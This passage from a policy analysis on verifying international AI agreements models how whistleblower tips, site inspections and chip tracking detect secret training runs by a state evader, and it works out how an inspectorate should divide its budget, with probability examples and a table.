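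Tips can arrive before training starts, because the evader first has to obtain chips, prepare a site and recruit staff. If these preparations take a year, a 23-day run is exposed to tips for almost 13 months. With a 2% chance of detection each month, the total chance rises from 1.5% to 23%. Tips can therefore catch short runs that site visits usually miss, sometimes before the model exists.

The monthly chance of a tip also depends on how many people know about the project. If each of 100 people independently has a 0.05% chance of reporting it in a given month, the chance of at least one report is 4.9% a month and 70% over two years. With 20 people, it is 1.0% a month and 21% over two years. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so sites that are hard to find by satellite may also produce fewer tips. Assuming independence is generous, because a government that frightens its citizens into silence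 lowers everyone's chance of reporting at once.

Assuming a constant monthly rate is probably too optimistic as well. Suppose that half of secret projects leak at 4% a month and the other half never leak. The average rate is 2% at the start, but after three years only 38% of the projects have been exposed, compared with 52% in the table. A project that has stayed secret for two years is more likely than a new one to be the kind that never leaks, so waiting longer becomes less and less likely to expose it.

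Inspectors also have to be able to act on a tip. If there is a 5% chance of a tip each month but only half of the inspections that follow find the run, the monthly chance of detection is 2.5%. The chance of detection over a year is then 26%, compared with 46% if every inspection found the run. If a treaty gives inspectors no right to visit unlisted sites, a tip may still warn other governments, but it will be harder to prove that the run exists.

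### The weakest part

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) finds that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part. The same is true in the games when the evader can choose between a listed and an unlisted site.

The rule does not apply when the evader has to pass several checks one after another. Suppose an evader must first obtain unregistered chips, with a 25% chance of being caught, and then run them at an unlisted site, with a 20% chance. If the checks fail independently, it escapes both with probability 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, so the total chance of detection is 40%, higher than for either check alone. An inspectorate should therefore ask whether the evader can avoid each new check by cheating in some other way.

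### Dividing 20 units of budget

Suppose an inspectorate has 20 units to spend. Looks at the 25 listed sites from the earlier example, five of them easy to check and 20 hard, cost one unit each. The rest of the budget pays for finding runs at unlisted sites, perhaps through analysts or rewards for whistleblowers. If the inspectorate spends b units on this, the chance of detecting a run at an unlisted site is

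q = 1 − exp(−0.02b)

The first unit adds about two percentage points, and later ones add slightly less. Assume for now that this spending does not help to find runs at listed sites. With 20 − b looks, the chance of detection at a listed site is

V = (20 − b) ÷ 45.6

The evader chooses the lower of V and q, so the inspectorate should make them equal.

| Looks at listed sites | Units for other detection | Detection at a listed site (V) | Detection at an unlisted site (q) | Value |
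|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 5 | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 11 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 15 | 11% | 26% | 11% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The best split is about nine looks and 11 units of other detection, which gives a value just under 20%. An inspectorate that spent everything on looks could report a 44% chance of detection at every site it knew about, but an evader with an unlisted site would run no risk.

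The answer changes if the other detection also works at listed sites, as in the simple model of tips. If it works equally well everywhere, looks add nothing to the guarantee, as before, so the inspectorate should spend all 20 units on other detection, and the value rises to 33%.

Tips may be less effective at listed sites, though, because a legal data centre has an innocent reason to be full of chips and engineers. If b units have half the effect there (0.01 in the formula instead of 0.02), the best split is about six looks and 14 units, and the value is 24%.

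Chip tracking also changes the split. Suppose it exposes a quarter of attempts to acquire enough unregistered chips for a run. This matches Epoch AI's median assumption for smuggling, although investigators often discover smuggling only after the chips have arrived. The evader now has to escape two checks in order to use an unlisted site, so

q = 1 − 0.75 × exp(−0.02b)

If the other detection again covers only unlisted sites, the best split moves to about 15 looks and five units, and the value rises from 20% to 32%. The penalty needed to deter the evader falls from about four times its gain from an undetected run to about twice that gain. Looks become more useful because tracking has already made the unlisted site riskier.

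The 20 units exclude the cost of tracking, which could be large. The improvement also disappears if the evader already had enough unregistered chips when tracking began. An inspectorate that had moved to 15 looks would then have a value of only 10%. An inspectorate should therefore be cautious about moving money from tips to visits until it has a good count of the older chips.

The figure of 0.02 is the hardest to estimate. If it is really 0.01, the plan with 9 looks and 11 units has a value of 10%, while the best plan has a value of 13%. If it is really 0.04, the same plan has a value of 20%, but 12 looks and 8 units would give 26%. The test installations suggested earlier could help narrow this range. Without them, an even split of 10 looks and 10 units would be a reasonable start, since its value at 0.02 is 18%.
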